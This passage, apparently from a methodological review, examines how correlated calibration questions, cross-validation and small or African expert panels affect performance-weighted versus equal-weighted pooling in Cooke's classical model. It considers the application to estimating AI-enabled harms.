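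|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 8.1% | 24.8% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 12.8% | 39.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 29.0% | 68.4% |

Adding related questions makes the problem worse, because the apparent evidence grows much faster than the real evidence. In the most extreme case, 100 related questions carried only as much information as about 13 unrelated ones. But real studies rarely ask more than 20, so the first two rows are the relevant ones for a new panel. A false rejection rate of 14 or 25 per cent is still serious for a panel with only one or two experts from each country.

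The corrected scores removed most of the excess rejections. The most accurate version rejected between 3.4 and 6.0 per cent of good experts in every setting when Calleo supplied the true correlations, but up to 12.9 per cent when the correlations had to be estimated from the experts' answers.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones, and no correction to the score can make up for this. Among experts whose ranges were only 65 per cent as wide as they should have been, the uncorrected score detected 65 per cent with 30 independent questions. With fairly strongly related questions, a correctly adjusted score detected only 34 per cent.

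The correction also failed to improve the pooled estimates. In a further simulation with eight experts and 20 questions, pools that used corrected scores did about as well on new questions as uncorrected pools, or slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for every expert, but most of the experts who lost influence deserved to lose it. Calleo therefore recommends the correction for interpreting scores and setting cut-offs, and does not present it as a way to improve forecasts.

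To see how much this might matter, Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies under several assumed design effects. Without correction, 75 per cent of the experts scored below 0.05. The share fell to 61 per cent with a design effect of 1.5 and 53 per cent with one of 2. A design effect of only 1.25 moved more than 5 per cent of the total weight in 29 per cent of the studies, and one of 2 did so in 44 per cent. Even at 2, a different expert received the most weight in only 9 per cent of studies. These results show how sensitive the scores are to the assumed design effect, but not how closely related the questions in those studies were.

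Calleo estimated the dependence from the experts' answers for three of the studies. The questions in these studies concerned similar quantities in several world regions and periods, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016.

| Study | Questions asked | Effective number, main estimate | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 10.9 | 8.2–15.2 |
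| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13.0 | 10.3–14.8 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 10.9 | 7.8–13.6 |

The correction did not make any of the panels acceptable as a whole. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts who had answered every question scored below 0.001 before the correction, and the best of them reached only 0.047 afterwards. In the terrorism study, one expert rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but that expert's corrected score ranged from 0.017 to 0.145 under other reasonable assumptions. The result was firmer in the oil study, where the best expert rose from 0.011 to 0.107 and stayed above 0.05 under every assumption Calleo tried.

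### What the correction assumes

Calleo assumes that the surprises follow a Gaussian copula, which means that they have a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution after each is rescaled. When questions have no position on a map, the analyst has to define the distance between them. Calleo counted how many of three attributes (type of quantity, region and period) differed between two questions, and assumed that correlation falls as this count rises. An analyst who chose different attributes could get a different result.

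The greater difficulty is that every expert faces the same set of true answers. If most of those answers are higher than the experts expected, the experts may share a bias, or one unexpected development may have raised many of the answers together. A single set of answers cannot fully separate these explanations. Calleo limits how far the estimated correlation can extend across the list, and the estimate reached this limit in all three case studies, so the effective numbers depend partly on the limit.

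The method also works poorly when a shared shock makes all the answers unusually spread out instead of pushing them in one direction. In simulations of such shocks, the corrected scores still rejected between 14 and 20 per cent of good experts. An unusually volatile year can't be distinguished from a panel of overconfident experts using the answers alone.

Historical data could help with both problems. An analyst with ten years of fraud figures from several countries could estimate how often the figures depart from expectations together. The harmful correlation is between these departures, not between the figures themselves. If fraud is rising in both Ghana and Kenya and the experts already expect this, the shared trend does not create that correlation.

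### A short list built from one indicator

Suppose an analyst has found one usable indicator of digital fraud and asks experts for its value in each of 13 African countries. The table shows how many independent questions these 13 are equivalent to at three possible design effects, and the common correlation that would produce each effect. The last column gives the score of an expert whose 90 per cent ranges miss six of the 13 true answers, with three falling below the range and three above.

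| Design effect | Effective number | Correlation between every pair | Score of an expert with six misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 13 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1.25 | 10.4 | 0.07 | 0.029 |
| 1.5 | 8.7 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.14 is enough to reduce the effective number of questions below the recommended minimum of ten and raise this expert's calibration score above 0.05. A correlation of 0.25 halves the effective number. Both values seem plausible for neighbouring countries that use the same payment companies and face the same criminal networks, though this is a guess until someone measures it. Calleo found that questions about the same world region were related in all three case studies, which is another reason for caution about a list confined to one continent.

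Spreading the same 13 questions over different topics would recover much of the loss. Calleo gives a version of the formula for questions that fall into groups, with correlation inside each group and none between groups. Applied to this list, it gives the following effective numbers:

| How the 13 questions are divided | Correlation of 0.25 within a topic | Correlation of 0.5 within a topic |
|---|---|---|
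| One topic in 13 countries | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Three topics, with 5, 4 and 4 questions | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Seven topics, six with 2 questions and one with 1 | 12.1 | 10.9 |

With a correlation of 0.5 within topics, spreading the same number of questions over three topics instead of one roughly doubles the information. The gain is smaller if the topics are related. In the three-topic list with a correlation of 0.25 within topics, a correlation of 0.1 between questions on different topics would reduce the effective number of questions from 10.1 to 8.5. An economic crisis that affected fraud, unemployment and internet use could cause such a correlation.

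Spreading questions over several years helps in the same way if the shared surprises are specific to one year, such as an election or a new scam, but helps less if those surprises last. In the case studies, questions about the same period were related in the two studies of violence but not in the study of oil and growth. Calleo recommends recording each question's region, period and type of quantity when designing the list, and reporting the effective number of questions next to the actual number.

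Varying the topics makes the questions more independent, but the new topics may be further from the harm that the panel is supposed to judge. Thirteen questions on digital fraud may amount to only six or seven independent tests. Spreading them across fraud, road deaths, crop yields and school enrolment brings that number closer to thirteen, but the value of most of the questions then depends on whether experts' performance on those other topics predicts how well they judge the harm.

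## Reanalyses of past studies: do performance weights beat a simple average?

Decades of completed studies provide evidence on whether good judgement carries over from some questions to others in the same study. Performance weights usually beat equal weights on questions that analysts held back, but by less than the original studies suggested, and mostly because they produced narrower ranges. It is harder to tell whether good judgement carries over from road deaths to AI-enabled fraud.

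### The archive and its first comparison

By 2006 analysts had run 45 expert panels with calibration questions, most of them at or with TU Delft. Cooke and Goossens gathered the results and offered the data to other researchers. The panels had between 4 and 77 experts and covered subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes, dams, banking and food poisoning. The later studies are better documented and more similar in design. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses data from 49 of them, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions.

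The performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score than the equally weighted pool in 44 of the first 45 panels. On statistical accuracy alone, it did better in 30 panels, tied in five and did worse in ten.

These comparisons are in-sample: the analysts scored each pool on the same questions they had used to set its weights. Suppose ten experts are equally good and only luck separates their scores. The luckiest gets the most weight, so the pool looks good on the questions where that expert was lucky. Choosing the cut-off on those same questions inflates the pool's score further.

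### Clemen's challenge and Cooke's reply

The ideal test would compare both pools with the true answers to the target questions, but those answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore use cross-validation: they use some of the calibration questions (the training set) to set the experts' weights and the rest (the test set) to score the pools.

Clemen was the first to apply this to the archive, removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21 per cent of the time, so Clemen saw no real difference between them. He compared equal weights to an index fund that expert stock pickers never beat.

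Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but objected that nobody knew how Clemen had picked the 14 studies and that Clemen's method was biased. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly and lowers the weight of those who answered it well. The method then tests the new weights on the removed question, which is the one they are worst suited to predict.

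Cooke later illustrated this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent and another at 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails they have equal weight, so the pooled chance of heads is 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the pooled chance of heads rises to 68 per cent. The removed tail therefore gets a probability of only 32 per cent. A removed head gets the same low probability, because the second expert then has more weight. If the analyst removes and predicts each toss in turn, the pooled probability of all ten results is almost 90 times lower than if the chance of heads had stayed at 50 per cent.

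The bias is therefore real, but the example doesn't show how large it was in Clemen's 14 studies. The example uses simpler weights than the classical model and assumes an even split of heads and tails, which makes the effect largest.

For his own test, Cooke took 13 older studies with at least 16 calibration questions each and split the questions in half. He set weights using each half and tested them on the other, which gave 26 comparisons. Performance weights had a higher combined score than the simple average in 20 of them. Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that figure assumes the comparisons are independent, when each study provided two with the same experts.

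Counting wins can also mislead. Both comparisons from a study of how radioactive material moves through soil count as wins for performance weights, although no pool in either comparison had an accuracy score above 0.001. The performance-weighted pools won because they were slightly more informative.

Other researchers got conflicting results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies in 2008 but none in 40 studies a year later. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) lists differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and the original ones, and describes errors in the software that Flandoli and colleagues used for a test of five data sets. Correcting errors did not always help performance weights. In a study of Vesuvius, Flandoli's team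 gave them a slightly higher combined score than the simple average (0.377 against 0.365), but their score was much lower when calculated with the checked software (0.231 against 0.380).

### Larger tests

Eggstaff and colleagues split the questions in each of 62 studies into training and test sets in every possible way, which gives 1,022 splits for a study with ten questions. When scores were averaged over training sets of every size, performance weights had the higher combined score in 45 of the 62 studies, and their score was typically more than twice that of equal weights.

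Eggstaff's team had split the longest studies into parts to keep the computing manageable, and counted each part as a separate study although the experts were the same. Colson and Cooke removed these parts, along with studies that were also in their own collection. Performance weights beat a simple average in 31 of the 40 remaining studies.

Colson and Cooke then used a corrected version of Eggstaff's software on the 33 studies in their own collection. They preferred training sets with 80 per cent of the questions, because smaller ones gave unstable weights that did not resemble those in the actual studies. With ten questions, this means setting weights on eight, testing them on the other two, and averaging over all 45 ways to choose the two. Performance weights beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. Results were similar for every training share from 50 to 90 per cent, with performance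 weights ahead in 22 to 26 studies. With shares of 20 to 40 per cent they were ahead in only 19 or 20, a lead that could easily be luck.

The combined score under performance weights was typically 3.4 times the score under equal weights in-sample, but only 1.4 times on the held-back questions. The worst case was a study in which eight experts judged how well surgical procedures work. Performance weights scored 0.61 in-sample, against 0.36 for equal weights, but scored less than half as high as equal weights on the held-back questions.

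When Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on all 49 later studies, performance weights beat the simple average in 42. The 49 studies include the 33 tested earlier, so this is not a separate confirmation. If the results for those 33 did not change, performance weights won in all 16 added studies.

| Reanalysis | Studies | Test questions | Performance weights ahead on the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
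| Cooke and Goossens | 45 | None held back | 44 of 45 |
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | 13 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible division | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 20 per cent | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 20 per cent | 42 of 49 |

The studies are less varied than you might think from these numbers. Six of the 33, for example, were about grants to enrol American children in health insurance. Cooke or his collaborators did much of this work, but the data are public, so others can repeat it.

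The gain from performance weights depends heavily on whether a panel has at least one very good expert. Among the 49 studies, the combined score under performance weights was typically 2.1 times the score under equal weights when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 times when it was lower. The numbers of experts and questions mattered less. A panel on AI harm with no well-calibrated member would therefore gain little from performance weights.

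### Narrower ranges, not better accuracy

A pool can get a higher combined score by being narrower, even if it is less accurate. This usually happened in the later studies. In Colson and Cooke's test, performance weights had about 75 per cent of the accuracy score of equal weights but twice the information. Across the 49 studies, the average accuracy score on held-back questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights.

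Cooke and colleagues think the gain in information justifies the loss in accuracy, because twice the information means 90 per cent ranges about half as wide. The gap between 0.43 and 0.54 is also tiny compared with the usual differences in accuracy within a panel. Judging pools this way is consistent with how the model weights experts.

But accuracy scores from such short tests are hard to interpret. Many of the tests had only two questions, and even a poor pool gets a respectable score on two questions. A pool whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time still averages about 0.33, while a pool with exactly the right probabilities averages about 0.56.

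On the same scale, an average of 0.54 corresponds to ranges that contain the truth about 88 per cent of the time, and 0.43 to ranges that contain it about 74 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because they assume that the medians are neither too high nor too low, and the studies with longer tests would give a somewhat higher figure for performance weights. Even so, they suggest that these pools were noticeably overconfident.

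Whether that matters depends on how the estimates are used. An insurer setting a price may welcome a range half as wide, but a regulator who wants to know how bad a harm could get may prefer equal weights, because they have more to lose from a range that is too narrow.

In Cooke's test with half the questions held back, performance weights were more accurate than equal weights in 13 of the 26 comparisons, tied in six and less accurate in seven. Those studies had longer lists of questions, which should give more reliable weights, but equal weights were also exceptionally inaccurate in several of them.

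Supporters of the model accept equal weights in some cases. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could run cross-validation as part of each study and use equal weights if performance weights do better only in-sample. Cooke and Goossens see "no scientific objection" to equal weights as long as the resulting pool is acceptably accurate.

### Best estimates

Some users want only a single best estimate. The classical model does not reward medians for being close to the truth, so any improvement in their accuracy is a side benefit. Cooke mentioned in 2008 that an earlier experiment had found no significant difference in accuracy between the medians of performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools. Eggstaff's team later found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because they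 reuse the same experts and questions repeatedly.

Cooke and colleagues compared both pools with the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians. In one example, a panel of 48 experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot, but they have much less effect on the median of a pooled distribution.

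Across 570 questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. The paper describes these as improvements of 65 and 46 per cent. Compared with averaging medians, performance weights cut the error by 39 per cent and equal weights by 32 per cent. Most of the benefit came from asking experts for full ranges and pooling them, which needs no calibration questions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12 per cent. That figure may be too high, because the weights appear to have come from the same questions used to measure the error.

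### Are the differences between experts only luck?

Equal weighting makes most sense if the differences in experts' scores are noise. Cooke and colleagues call this the random-expert hypothesis. It implies that an expert who scores well had a good day or a lucky set of questions, and would do no better than anyone else on the next set. *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* (Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, 2021) investigates this hypothesis, and *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports results for the 49 later studies.

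The test shuffles the answers within each panel 1,000 times. Each time, a computer randomly reassigns the experts' answers to each question, so that every made-up expert has a mixture of real experts' answers. If only luck separates the experts, the real panel's scores should resemble those of the shuffled panels. If some experts are consistently better, the real panel should have a few high scores that shuffling removes, because it mixes the good experts' answers with everyone else's.

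The real panel's average accuracy score was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies, compared with about half expected by chance. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with two or three expected by chance. The result for each panel's best accuracy score was weaker, but still very unlikely to be due to chance.

Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance might explain the differences in about 10 of the 49 panels. This figure is at best a rough indication, because they get it by adding up the panels' p-values, and a p-value is not the probability that chance explains a result.

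They argue that equal weighting implies the random-expert hypothesis, so evidence against one is evidence against the other. They also complain that supporters of equal weights have so far only had to raise doubts, not defend the hypothesis with data. But someone can accept that experts differ and still prefer equal weights because they think ten questions measure the differences too poorly to be useful. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers still disagree about the merits of performance weights.

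The test also can't distinguish skill from a lucky match between an expert's habits and a particular list of questions. If one panelist always guesses high, and a new scam has pushed up fraud in every country on the list, that panelist will do well on question after question. Shuffling will then show a real difference between the experts, even though the panelist's advantage would disappear in a year when fraud fell.

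### What the archive leaves untested

Cross-validation has a similar weakness. The same team wrote the held-back and training questions for the same experts, often about the same kind of quantity. If the true answers tend to move together, as Calleo's estimates suggest they did in three studies, weights can look more reliable than they would be on a new subject. The archive therefore shows how well performance carries over between similar questions, but researchers need deliberately unrelated questions to test how well it carries over to another field.

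In a few studies, including one of Dutch office rents, the answers to the target questions did become known. The 16 calibration questions in the rent study were about published rent indices for large cities, and the 15 target questions were about rents for buildings that an investment firm managed. A year later the analysts obtained the actual rents. Performance weights had an accuracy score of 0.35 on the target questions, against 0.18 for equal weights, and produced much narrower distributions. This is better evidence than cross-validation provides, but the target questions were very similar to the calibration questions.

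Calibration questions on a closely related subject do not guarantee that performance weights will beat equal weights. In a study of space debris, the calibration questions asked how many tracked particles entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, and the targets concerned debris over the following ten years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random. In Cooke's test, performance weights were less accurate than equal weights on both halves of the list of calibration questions. An analyst who asked AI specialists for yearly counts of reported incidents could have the same problem.

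A good average record also does not validate the weights in any particular study. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method but "not a specific PW [performance weights] combination".

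The archive contains little evidence about non-Western panels. According to Cooke's 2016 supplement, organisations in North America or Europe commissioned nearly all of the 33 studies. One exception is a study of earthquake and volcano hazards at possible sites for radioactive waste in Japan, commissioned by the country's Nuclear Waste Management Organization and the Obayashi Corporation. The supplement lists no African organisation. The 16 later additions include a study of IQ and earnings in India and forecasts of emissions from Mexico, but none has an African country as its named subject.

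These lists do not give the experts' nationalities, and a study's subject is a poor guide to them. Researchers studying deaths from the Kuwaiti oil fires, for example, questioned European experts about the effects of fine particles. The lists therefore do not show how many panels were non-Western, though the number is probably small. Colson and Cooke also left out a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, in which 72 experts served on 134 panels, because the panels overlapped too much to count as independent.

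## Field studies with African and global panels

The World Health Organization (WHO) study that Colson and Cooke left out of their tests covered every region, including Africa. Analysts have since used the classical model in food safety studies in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda, and in a second, much larger WHO study published in 2026. These studies show that the method is practical with African panels, but they are weaker evidence that its weights beat a simple average there.

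The two WHO studies examined what share of a disease's cases comes from food, rather than from water, animals or other people, and which foods are responsible. The three-country study examined only which foods cause the foodborne cases. Many countries have little data on either question, so analysts have to rely on experts, as they do for AI harm. But governments and United Nations agencies have published statistics on food and health for decades, so analysts have far more material for calibration questions than they do for AI.

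*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) assesses how the experts did in the first WHO study, and *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017) gives part of that study's results. Sapp, Amaya and colleagues ran the three African panels and reported on them in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* (2022). *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details of the latest study.

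| | First WHO study (2013–14) | Three African countries | 2026 WHO study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places judged | 14 groups of countries | Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Rwanda | 17 groups of countries |
| Experts | 72 | 27 | 160 |
| Distinct panels | 112 | 3 | 505 |
| Calibration questions per panel | 10 to 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Accuracy scores above 0.05 | 4 of 72 experts | None | 11% of scores |

### Recruiting and questioning experts at a distance

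None of these panels met in person. In the first WHO study, trained interviewers asked each expert the calibration questions over Skype or the phone, partly to prevent them from looking up the answers. The experts then answered the target questions alone and could consult any source. By Hoffmann and colleagues' count, WHO invited 100 people, of whom 78 completed the interview and 73 returned target answers. The team translated the material into French, Russian, Spanish and Chinese and trained interviewers who spoke those languages. Neither the interviewers nor the experts had taken part in this kind of exercise before.

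Sapp and colleagues recruited unpaid experts for each country, mostly vets and biologists with doctorates. The experts were interviewed over Zoom for 60 to 90 minutes, then had two weeks to answer the target questions.

| | Ethiopia | Burkina Faso | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| People identified | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| Sent details of their background | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Newly enrolled | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Dropped out | 6 | 0 | 0 |
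| Carried over from the Ethiopian panel | – | 3 | 2 |
| Gave estimates | 11 | 12 | 9 |

Six experts dropped out, citing other commitments or the COVID-19 pandemic. Twenty-seven people filled the 32 panel places, because some served twice. The team had to identify 23 to 31 candidates to fill each panel of 9 to 12. At that rate, a country with a dozen specialists in AI and agricultural credit would supply four or five panelists.

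The 2026 study began with a public call that drew more than 850 applicants, of whom 290 qualified. WHO found others through its own networks. 196 people agreed to take part, and 160 gave target answers that the team could analyse. Some of the others ran out of time, and some withdrew once they understood the questions. WHO didn't select anyone employed in industry. An AI study that copied this rule would exclude much of the world's AI expertise. The work ran from December 2023 to October 2025 (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026, *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*).

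The 2026 team looked for interviewers who could work in Arabic, French, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish as well as English, and paired experts with interviewers in the same region or a similar time zone. Only about 15 interviews were in a language other than English, and in three cases a colleague joined to help translate. None of the studies reports scores by language, so it is unclear whether answering in a second language made experts less accurate.

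### How close the calibration questions were to home

The three African panels answered the same ten questions, which were about Africa but not about any of the three countries under study. One question was how many Ebola cases Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea reported in total in the 2013–16 outbreak. Others were about deaths from diarrhoea among young children in Mali, and how much animal protein the average Ugandan ate per day between 2005 and 2013.

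This design let the team reuse the answers of experts who served on two panels. But an Ethiopian food scientist's score reflects their judgement about Guinea, Mali and Uganda, and the analysts had to assume that the score would hold for Ethiopia. Sapp and colleagues expected experts to give wider ranges on subjects they knew less well, so the questions tested whether the experts recognised the limits of their knowledge. All ten questions came from three themes, though, so they probably amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

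In the first WHO study, the questions differed by type of hazard (a microbe, parasite or chemical that can make people ill) but hardly at all by region. For one question, experts estimated the average level of lead in Nigerian children's blood, as given in a 2010 United Nations report. For another, they estimated what share of its vegetables the world's most import-dependent region imported.

The 2026 study was meant to fix this. It reports a set of 41 questions, although its appendix prints 50. Software selected 13 for each expert according to the hazard and region they had chosen to judge. Experts who chose several regions answered extra questions for each.

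The tailoring was only partial. According to the report's tables, a panel on a diarrhoeal disease in Africa answered these 13 questions:

| What the questions were about | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 6 | The highest death rate among cholera patients in any African Union country in 2023; the share of young children with diarrhoea in sub-Saharan Africa who received rehydration salts and zinc |
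| The whole world, or poorer countries in general | 4 | The gap between the countries that eat the most and the least meat |
| Other regions | 3 | Piped water in rural Latin America; open defecation in Oceania |

Panels on chemicals got even fewer local questions. A panel judging lead in Africa answered eight questions about chemicals, and only one of them concerned Africa. It was also the only one about lead, and was about the amount researchers had found in the gills of carp from a reservoir in Lesotho. The other seven included questions about cadmium in Baltic fish, deaths from asbestos in Britain, and lung cancer in a part of Chile with arsenic in its water. These are adjacent questions in Cooke and Goossens's sense, though some are only very distantly related to lead in Africa.

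Chemical panels also scored worse. The equally weighted pools had an average accuracy of about 0.24 for the six chemicals and 0.50 for the 14 diarrhoeal diseases. Distant questions may be the reason, but chemical specialists might be worse at judging uncertainty, or their questions might have been harder.

The wording may also have confused some experts. One question gives the share of rural people in Latin America and the Caribbean who had piped water in 2000, 54.7 per cent, and asks for the percentage change by 2019. An expert who thinks the share rose to 70 per cent should answer 28, not 15, which is the rise in percentage points. Another question asks for a "percentage point difference" but supplies the formula for a percentage change. Experts who misread such a question are likely to miss the true value even if they know the subject well, and misreading is presumably more common among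 people working in a second language.

### Why so few experts passed

In the first WHO study, 4 of the 72 experts (6 per cent) passed the 0.05 threshold for statistical accuracy. Aspinall and colleagues put the equivalent figure at 29 per cent for the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed. In 2026 about 11 per cent of scores were above the threshold, compared with 26 per cent of experts in the larger set of 49 studies.

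None of the 27 African experts in the three-country study passed. Their ranges were narrow and missed the true answer too often, which Sapp and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. If each expert had independently had a 27 per cent chance of passing, the rate Sapp and colleagues quote for experts in earlier studies, the probability that all of them would fail would be about 1 in 5,000. But their results were not independent, because they all faced the same ten questions, and three or four surprising answers could have made them all fail.

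The 2026 results do not support the conclusion that African experts are unusually overconfident. That study divides each WHO region into country groups by national income, from A (the richest) to D (the poorest), and the table below gives average scores for several of these groups. "Performance weights" here means item weights with the cut-off chosen to give the best combined score.

| Countries judged | Experts' accuracy | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, performance weights | Combined score, equal weights | Combined score, performance weights |
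|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AB (e.g. South Africa, Botswana) | 0.023 | 0.458 | 0.399 | 0.155 | 0.301 |
| Africa C (e.g. Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria) | 0.002 | 0.444 | 0.339 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Africa D (e.g. Ethiopia, Mali, Uganda) | 0.024 | 0.396 | 0.243 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Europe A (e.g. France, Germany) | 0.012 | 0.423 | 0.363 | 0.168 | 0.285 |
| Americas A (e.g. United States, Canada) | 0.014 | 0.368 | 0.428 | 0.237 | 0.450 |
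| Americas C (e.g. Bolivia, Haiti) | 0.013 | 0.372 | 0.378 | 0.165 | 0.267 |
| South-East Asia CD (e.g. Bangladesh, Nepal) | 0.038 | 0.453 | 0.277 | 0.178 | 0.188 |
| Western Pacific B (e.g. China, Malaysia) | 0.041 | 0.310 | 0.397 | 0.113 | 0.311 |

On average, experts who judged the richest and poorest African groups scored higher than those who judged the rich countries of Europe and North America. Those who judged Africa C scored much lower. For diarrhoeal diseases, they answered the same 13 questions as the other African panels, so the gap probably reflects who happened to take part. Panels on every continent had low scores, and because most scores were close to zero, these averages also depend heavily on a few high scorers.

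Lack of training is one likely cause. Experts in the 2026 study could watch short videos and do a practice exercise, in which they answered six questions and saw how often their ranges had contained the truth. Those who did both had an average accuracy of 0.042, compared with 0.015 for those who only watched the videos and 0.003 for the experts in the first WHO study. Experts in the 2026 study also gave wider ranges than those in the first study, as you would expect if they were less overconfident.

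Nane and colleagues credit the training for the improvement. They may be right, but experts chose whether to do the exercise, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to do it. The questions also changed between the two studies. The three-country study fits the same pattern, since its experts all watched a training video and the article mentions no practice questions with feedback.

Remote interviews may also have lowered the scores. Sapp and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier American study of food and water, which was conducted in person and in which a large proportion of the experts were well calibrated. But that study also differed in its experts, country and questions, and all three studies here were remote, so they can't be compared with one another to isolate the effect of format. Questions with correlated answers and cultural differences in how people express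 confidence could also have lowered the scores.

### How the pools did

Although every African expert in the three-country study failed, the pooled distributions did well, with accuracy scores of 0.7 for Ethiopia and Rwanda and 0.4 for Burkina Faso. This can happen because overconfident people are often wrong in different directions. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that a number lies between 10 and 20, another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 40 and 50, and the true number is 30. Both experts miss, but the 90 per cent range of an equally weighted pool runs from about 11 to 49, which includes 30.

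However, the three scores are in-sample. The team reports that performance weights did better than equal weights in every country, but the article gives no scores for the equally weighted pools, so readers can't tell by how much. The three results also aren't independent, because the panels shared their questions and some of their members. Sapp and colleagues found that removing any one expert or question changed the pool's performance only slightly, which is reassuring because weights based on ten questions can be unstable.

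The first WHO study allows a proper comparison of performance weights and equal weights, though again only in-sample. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 69 per cent of the 112 distinct panels, against 97 per cent of the 33 earlier studies. Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 62 per cent. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the compromises needed to run the study on this scale.

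As in the archive of earlier studies, performance weights helped mostly by narrowing the ranges. The average information score was 1.56 for individual experts, about 0.5 for equally weighted pools and 1.14 for performance-weighted pools. Equally weighted pools were slightly more accurate, but nearly all pools of both kinds had accuracy scores above 0.05. Many panels differed by only one or two members, so the 112 comparisons provide much less evidence than 112 separate tests would. The team ruled out testing the weights on held-back questions because of this overlap and the computing required.

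In 2026, performance weights matched or beat equal weights on the combined score in 69 per cent of panels. For the three African groups, performance weights lowered average accuracy but more than doubled the information score. Accuracy fell slightly for Africa AB, from 0.458 to 0.399, but sharply for Africa D, from 0.396 to 0.243. Africa D's combined score rose by only about a quarter.

The 2026 figures are in-sample, so that gain might not hold up on held-back questions. In Colson and Cooke's reanalysis, the advantage of performance weights shrank considerably on such questions. The 2026 figures might not shrink in the same way because, unlike Colson and Cooke's, they compare averages across many panels. Still, an advantage of a quarter could not shrink much before it became negligible. These results give no strong reason to prefer performance weights for the poorest African countries.

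The Asian and Latin American groups show no consistent pattern either, so "non-Western panels" is too broad a category for predicting how performance weights will perform. The weights nearly tripled the average combined score for Western Pacific B and improved accuracy. For South-East Asia CD, they raised the combined score by only about 5 per cent and cut accuracy from 0.453 to 0.277.

### Small panels

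Part of the explanation for Africa D may be the size of the panels. The 2026 study had 505 distinct panels, of which 150 had only four experts and 449 had fewer than ten. These are the average accuracy scores by panel size:

| Experts on the panel | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.388 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 0.444 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 0.376 | 0.335 |
| 8 | 0.370 | 0.406 |
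| 10 | 0.413 | 0.487 |
| 12 | 0.599 | 0.623 |
| 16 | 0.349 | 0.491 |
| 22 | 0.541 | 0.723 |

Equal weights were more accurate on panels of four to seven experts, and performance weights on panels of eight to twelve. Results for larger panels were mixed, with equal weights more accurate at 13, 14, 15 and 17 experts. Only 56 panels had ten or more members, so each of those averages is based on very few cases. Across panel sizes, the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.82 for performance weights and 0.21 for equal weights.

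Performance weighting needs at least one good expert to give weight to. If 11 per cent of experts pass the threshold and panels form at random, the chance of including at least one who passes is about 37 per cent for a panel of four, 69 per cent for a panel of ten and 90 per cent for a panel of twenty. On a small panel, performance weighting often gives the most weight to the least bad of several overconfident experts, while equal weighting at least keeps all their different errors in the pool.

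Small panels also make it more likely that one expert determines the result. In 109 of the 505 panels, two or more weighting methods tied for the best combined score, and Nane and colleagues explain that this can happen when a single expert gets all the weight. An analyst with only four or five specialists on AI harm in a country would do better to use equal weights, or at least to publish both the equal-weighted and performance-weighted estimates.

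### Borrowing experts from other regions

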